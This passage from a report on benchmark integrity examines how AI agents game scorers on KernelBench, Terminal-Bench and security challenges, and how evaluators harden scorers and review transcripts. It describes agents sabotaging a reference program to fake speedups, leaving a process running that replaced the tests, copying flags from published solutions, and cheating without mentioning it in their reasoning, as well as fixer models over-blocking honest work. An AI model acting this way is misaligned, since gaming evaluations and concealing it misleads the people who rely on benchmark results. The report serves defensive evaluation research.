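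The hacker can read the scorer's code for most of the loop, although the loop is meant to protect against agents that can't. This extra knowledge lets a weak model help harden the scorer against stronger ones. For example, KernelBench rewards a program for running faster than a reference program. One hacker with access to the code slowed the reference down, much like sabotaging an opponent in a match, and got a reported speedup of more than 93,000 times. None of 49 attackers without the code found this exploit.

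When many tasks share software, the fixers also share their repairs through a common pool, so a fixer on one task can import a defence that another has found. These imports happen in extra rounds that don't count towards the limit of ten, so the KernelBench run lasted 14 rounds.

### When a repair rejects honest work

On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved time by replacing the solver with a fixed reference solution. The fixers then blocked the standard way of submitting custom GPU code, even though the task's instructions recommend it. The loop accepted this change because the reference solution doesn't use that method and so still passed.

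The table gives results for one KernelBench task. The scorer has no logic specific to that task, so the benchmark's other basic tasks use the same scorer. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the known exploits, following public reports of cheating on KernelBench.

| Version of the scorer | Known exploits that worked | Honest Gemini 3.1 Pro solutions accepted | Honest Claude Opus 4.7 solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
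| Original | 62% | 98% | 90% |
| Loop, round 11 | 0% | 94% | 22% |
| Loop, final round | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final round, after relaxing two checks | 0% | 98% | 92% |

In the final round of the loop, the scorer blocked every cheat, but it also blocked every honest solution. The researchers then showed a fixer an honest solution that had failed, and the fixer relaxed the two checks responsible. The fall from 62% to 0% is therefore a real improvement only in the last row.

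In round 11, a fixer had noticed part of the problem by testing the standard method. It narrowed the check, but two rounds later the loop imported the broad version again from the shared pool. The round 11 scorer also accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions but only 22% of Opus's, because the two models tend to use different programming styles and one of the remaining checks broke Opus's usual style. A ranking of models based on that scorer would have put Gemini far ahead for a reason unrelated to skill.

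A scorer can also have a low cheating rate because it rejects almost everything. In round 5, the scorer let through 5% of known exploits but accepted no honest solutions. With the same two checks relaxed, it accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 41% of the exploits.

The final 0% has two further limits. The researchers counted a cheat as successful only if it produced a reported speedup of at least 12 times, so the 0% doesn't rule out smaller undeserved gains. They also generated the attacks once and rescored the same submissions against every version. They argue that an attacker who never sees the scorer or its verdicts would submit the same code each time. That is reasonable for a single attempt, but an agent that learns its score after each round of a tournament could adapt.

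Zhong and colleagues used a model as the solver on Terminal-Bench, which makes false rejections less likely but doesn't rule them out. The solver tries only once per edit, so a patch that blocks 30% of legitimate solutions would still pass that check about 70% of the time. In a task about repairing a statistical program, the fixer added a test that compared intermediate calculations with a reference. The test stopped cheats that merely reported success, but it also rejected solutions that used a slightly different, valid formula. Overall, the share of honest attempts that passed on Terminal-Bench fell from 76% to 65%.

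Zeng and colleagues replaced the single check with three. A reviewer reads each patch for changes to what the task requires, a program replays saved honest solutions, and a solver attempts the task afresh. All 11 saved solutions still passed after one patch, but the fresh attempt showed that the patch excluded a file a new solution needed. Claude Opus 5's honest pass rate on their Terminal-Bench tasks fell from 93% to 91% with all three checks, and to 71% with none.

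### Why Terminal-Bench was harder to repair

On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the June version of the loop reduced the success rate of known exploits only from 50% to 39%. It did better against attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro devised without hints, cutting their success rate from 39% to 17%.

One reason is that Terminal-Bench tasks have less in common than KernelBench tasks. Fixes from the whole KernelBench batch went into a shared scorer, and the final version in the table includes work from 13 other tasks. Terminal-Bench tasks share some standard test scripts, but each task has its own tests, so many fixes help only one task.

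The more important reason is that Terminal-Bench's tests ran in the container where the agent had just been working. However carefully a fixer wrote a test, the agent might already have altered the system it ran on. All eight known exploits tampered with software that the tests depend on. The most successful one left a program running that replaced the tests when they arrived, and its success rate fell only from 87% to 73%.

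A few tasks can't be checked in this environment. In one, the agent must overwrite a file repeatedly so that nobody can recover it, but from inside the container the result looks the same as deleting the file.

In a follow-up, Zeng and colleagues test the explanation about shared containers by moving the scorer into a separate environment before the loop starts. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5's attacks succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

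| Version of the tasks | Known exploits | New attacks, scorer hidden | New attacks, scorer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 70% | 99% |
| Separate scorer only | 18% | 30% | 96% |
| Loop only | 82% | 33% | 93% |
| Separate scorer and loop | 5% | 12% | 63% |

The loop alone left 82% of known exploits working, while separation alone left 18%. This is strong evidence that the shared container was the main obstacle in June, although the two studies used different models and task sets.

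The 5% offers limited reassurance because people had devised the known exploits for the original design, and many no longer served a purpose once the scorer moved. Attackers who could read the scorer still succeeded 63% of the time, five times as often as those who couldn't, so the repaired tasks depend heavily on keeping the scorer secret. That is a serious weakness for a public benchmark, because its scoring code may end up in a model's training data.

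### Reviewing what agents did

A transcript records an agent's messages, commands and results during a run. A reviewer can read it to see how the agent got its score, including any cheats that no designer anticipated.

For *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues ran six models on 240 security challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden flag. Their system puts each agent's actions in order, finds the first step that actually attacked the target, and checks whether the flag appeared before or after it. Of the 1,056 flags that agents recovered, 72.9% appeared after an actual attack. People confirmed that agents had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support.

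Most of the unsupported flags resulted from flaws in the challenges, which exposed the flag in 151 cases. Only 17 cases involved an agent remembering the answer or looking it up. In one of those 17, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target over the network, so it found the organisers' published solution and took the flag from there. A reviewer should discard that result, but when a challenge exposes its flag, the challenge needs to be fixed.

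To check the system, security researchers judged 92 runs without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its findings of a genuine attack and 86.7% of its findings of no attack, though they may have been wrong too. If they were always right and the same disagreement rates applied to all flagged runs, about 50 supported flags would become unsupported and about 20 unsupported flags would become supported. The unsupported share would rise from 16% to about 19%. That share is therefore fairly reliable, but more than one in eight findings of no attack may be wrong.

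Simpler methods did much worse. A search for suspicious keywords in the command that first revealed the flag marked 28.2% of the supported flags and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, barely better than guessing. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, depending on what came before it.

Models can review far more transcripts than people can, but they need guidance. CAISI first had models report anything suspicious, then had people go through the reports and refine the rules. The models became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what was and wasn't cheating. CAISI also combined the verdicts of several models, because a single model sometimes made mistakes. People then validated every successful case that CAISI reported.

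Clearer rules reduced false accusations as well. In one prompt, CAISI had told agents not to look up any additional information about a vulnerability. Human researchers would normally download the affected program's source code, so the rule banned a legitimate method. The revised prompt allows the download but forbids looking up existing analyses and attacks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes a similar combination of a model-based monitor and manual review. AISI treats its detected cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. It also found that reading an agent's written reasoning can't replace review, because models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

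Designers can avoid some of these judgments by planting weaknesses, as Roth and colleagues did in their text games. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does the same for command-line tasks. One task in *CheatBench* (2026) is a drawing competition against five artificial opponents, in which the leaderboard's files reveal where to find the secret judging criteria. Every valid entry stays in sixth place however good it is, which gives the agent a reason to look for the criteria. Reading them counts as cheating, but noticing where they are does not. Such tests measure how often an agent exploits the planted weakness, but an agent that ignores it may still exploit a flaw the designers missed.

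### Auditing first or reviewing every run

An audit before release prevents damage, and its cost doesn't grow with the number of runs. Zhong and colleagues estimate that all their hardening and testing cost about $5,000 in model use, which is small for a benchmark that many developers rely on. But an audit finds only the flaws its attacker is able to find, and later models may be better at finding them.

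Reviewing each run afterwards can catch new kinds of cheating, including cheating by the people who enter agents. Terminal-Bench's organisers removed one submission that carried encrypted solutions and another that had uploaded the tests, which its developer said was an accident. Zhong and colleagues point out that no fix to a scorer can stop a developer from supplying the answers. Saved transcripts also help when a flaw is discovered later. After someone found that agents could look up solutions in SWE-bench's version history, outsiders used published records to identify the affected results.

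Review delays results and can produce false accusations. AISI warns that checking for cheating slows down its results, while faster model releases leave evaluators less time. False accusations become a larger problem when cheating is rare. If 10 runs in 1,000 involve cheating, a monitor that catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest runs will flag 9 cheating runs and about 50 honest ones, so about 85% of its accusations will be wrong.

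Benchmarks differ on whether a model's verdict should change the score. In *GPUPhysBench*, Claude Opus 5 audits every run, and any violation counts as a failure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system in which a judge examines submissions that pass the tests, and those it classes as successful cheats get no reward. Houlamy and colleagues argue that a person should decide, because the agent writes much of its own transcript and could mislead a monitor. Human judgment is safer for a published ranking. Automatic penalties make more sense in training, where a few wrong verdicts among many thousands do less harm. To avoid failing valid solutions, the Beam system also checks whether hidden tests require something that the task never stated.

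Detecting a cheat late does more damage in an arena than in a fixed test. In a fixed test, the evaluator can delete the cheater's result. In a tournament of unchanging programs, the organisers must also remove the cheater's matches from every opponent's record and recalculate the ratings. If agents revise their programs between rounds, recalculating isn't enough, because opponents have already changed their code in response to false results. Designers of these tournaments therefore have the strongest reason to audit the arena in advance. They should also check each round's results before copying the logs to the agents.
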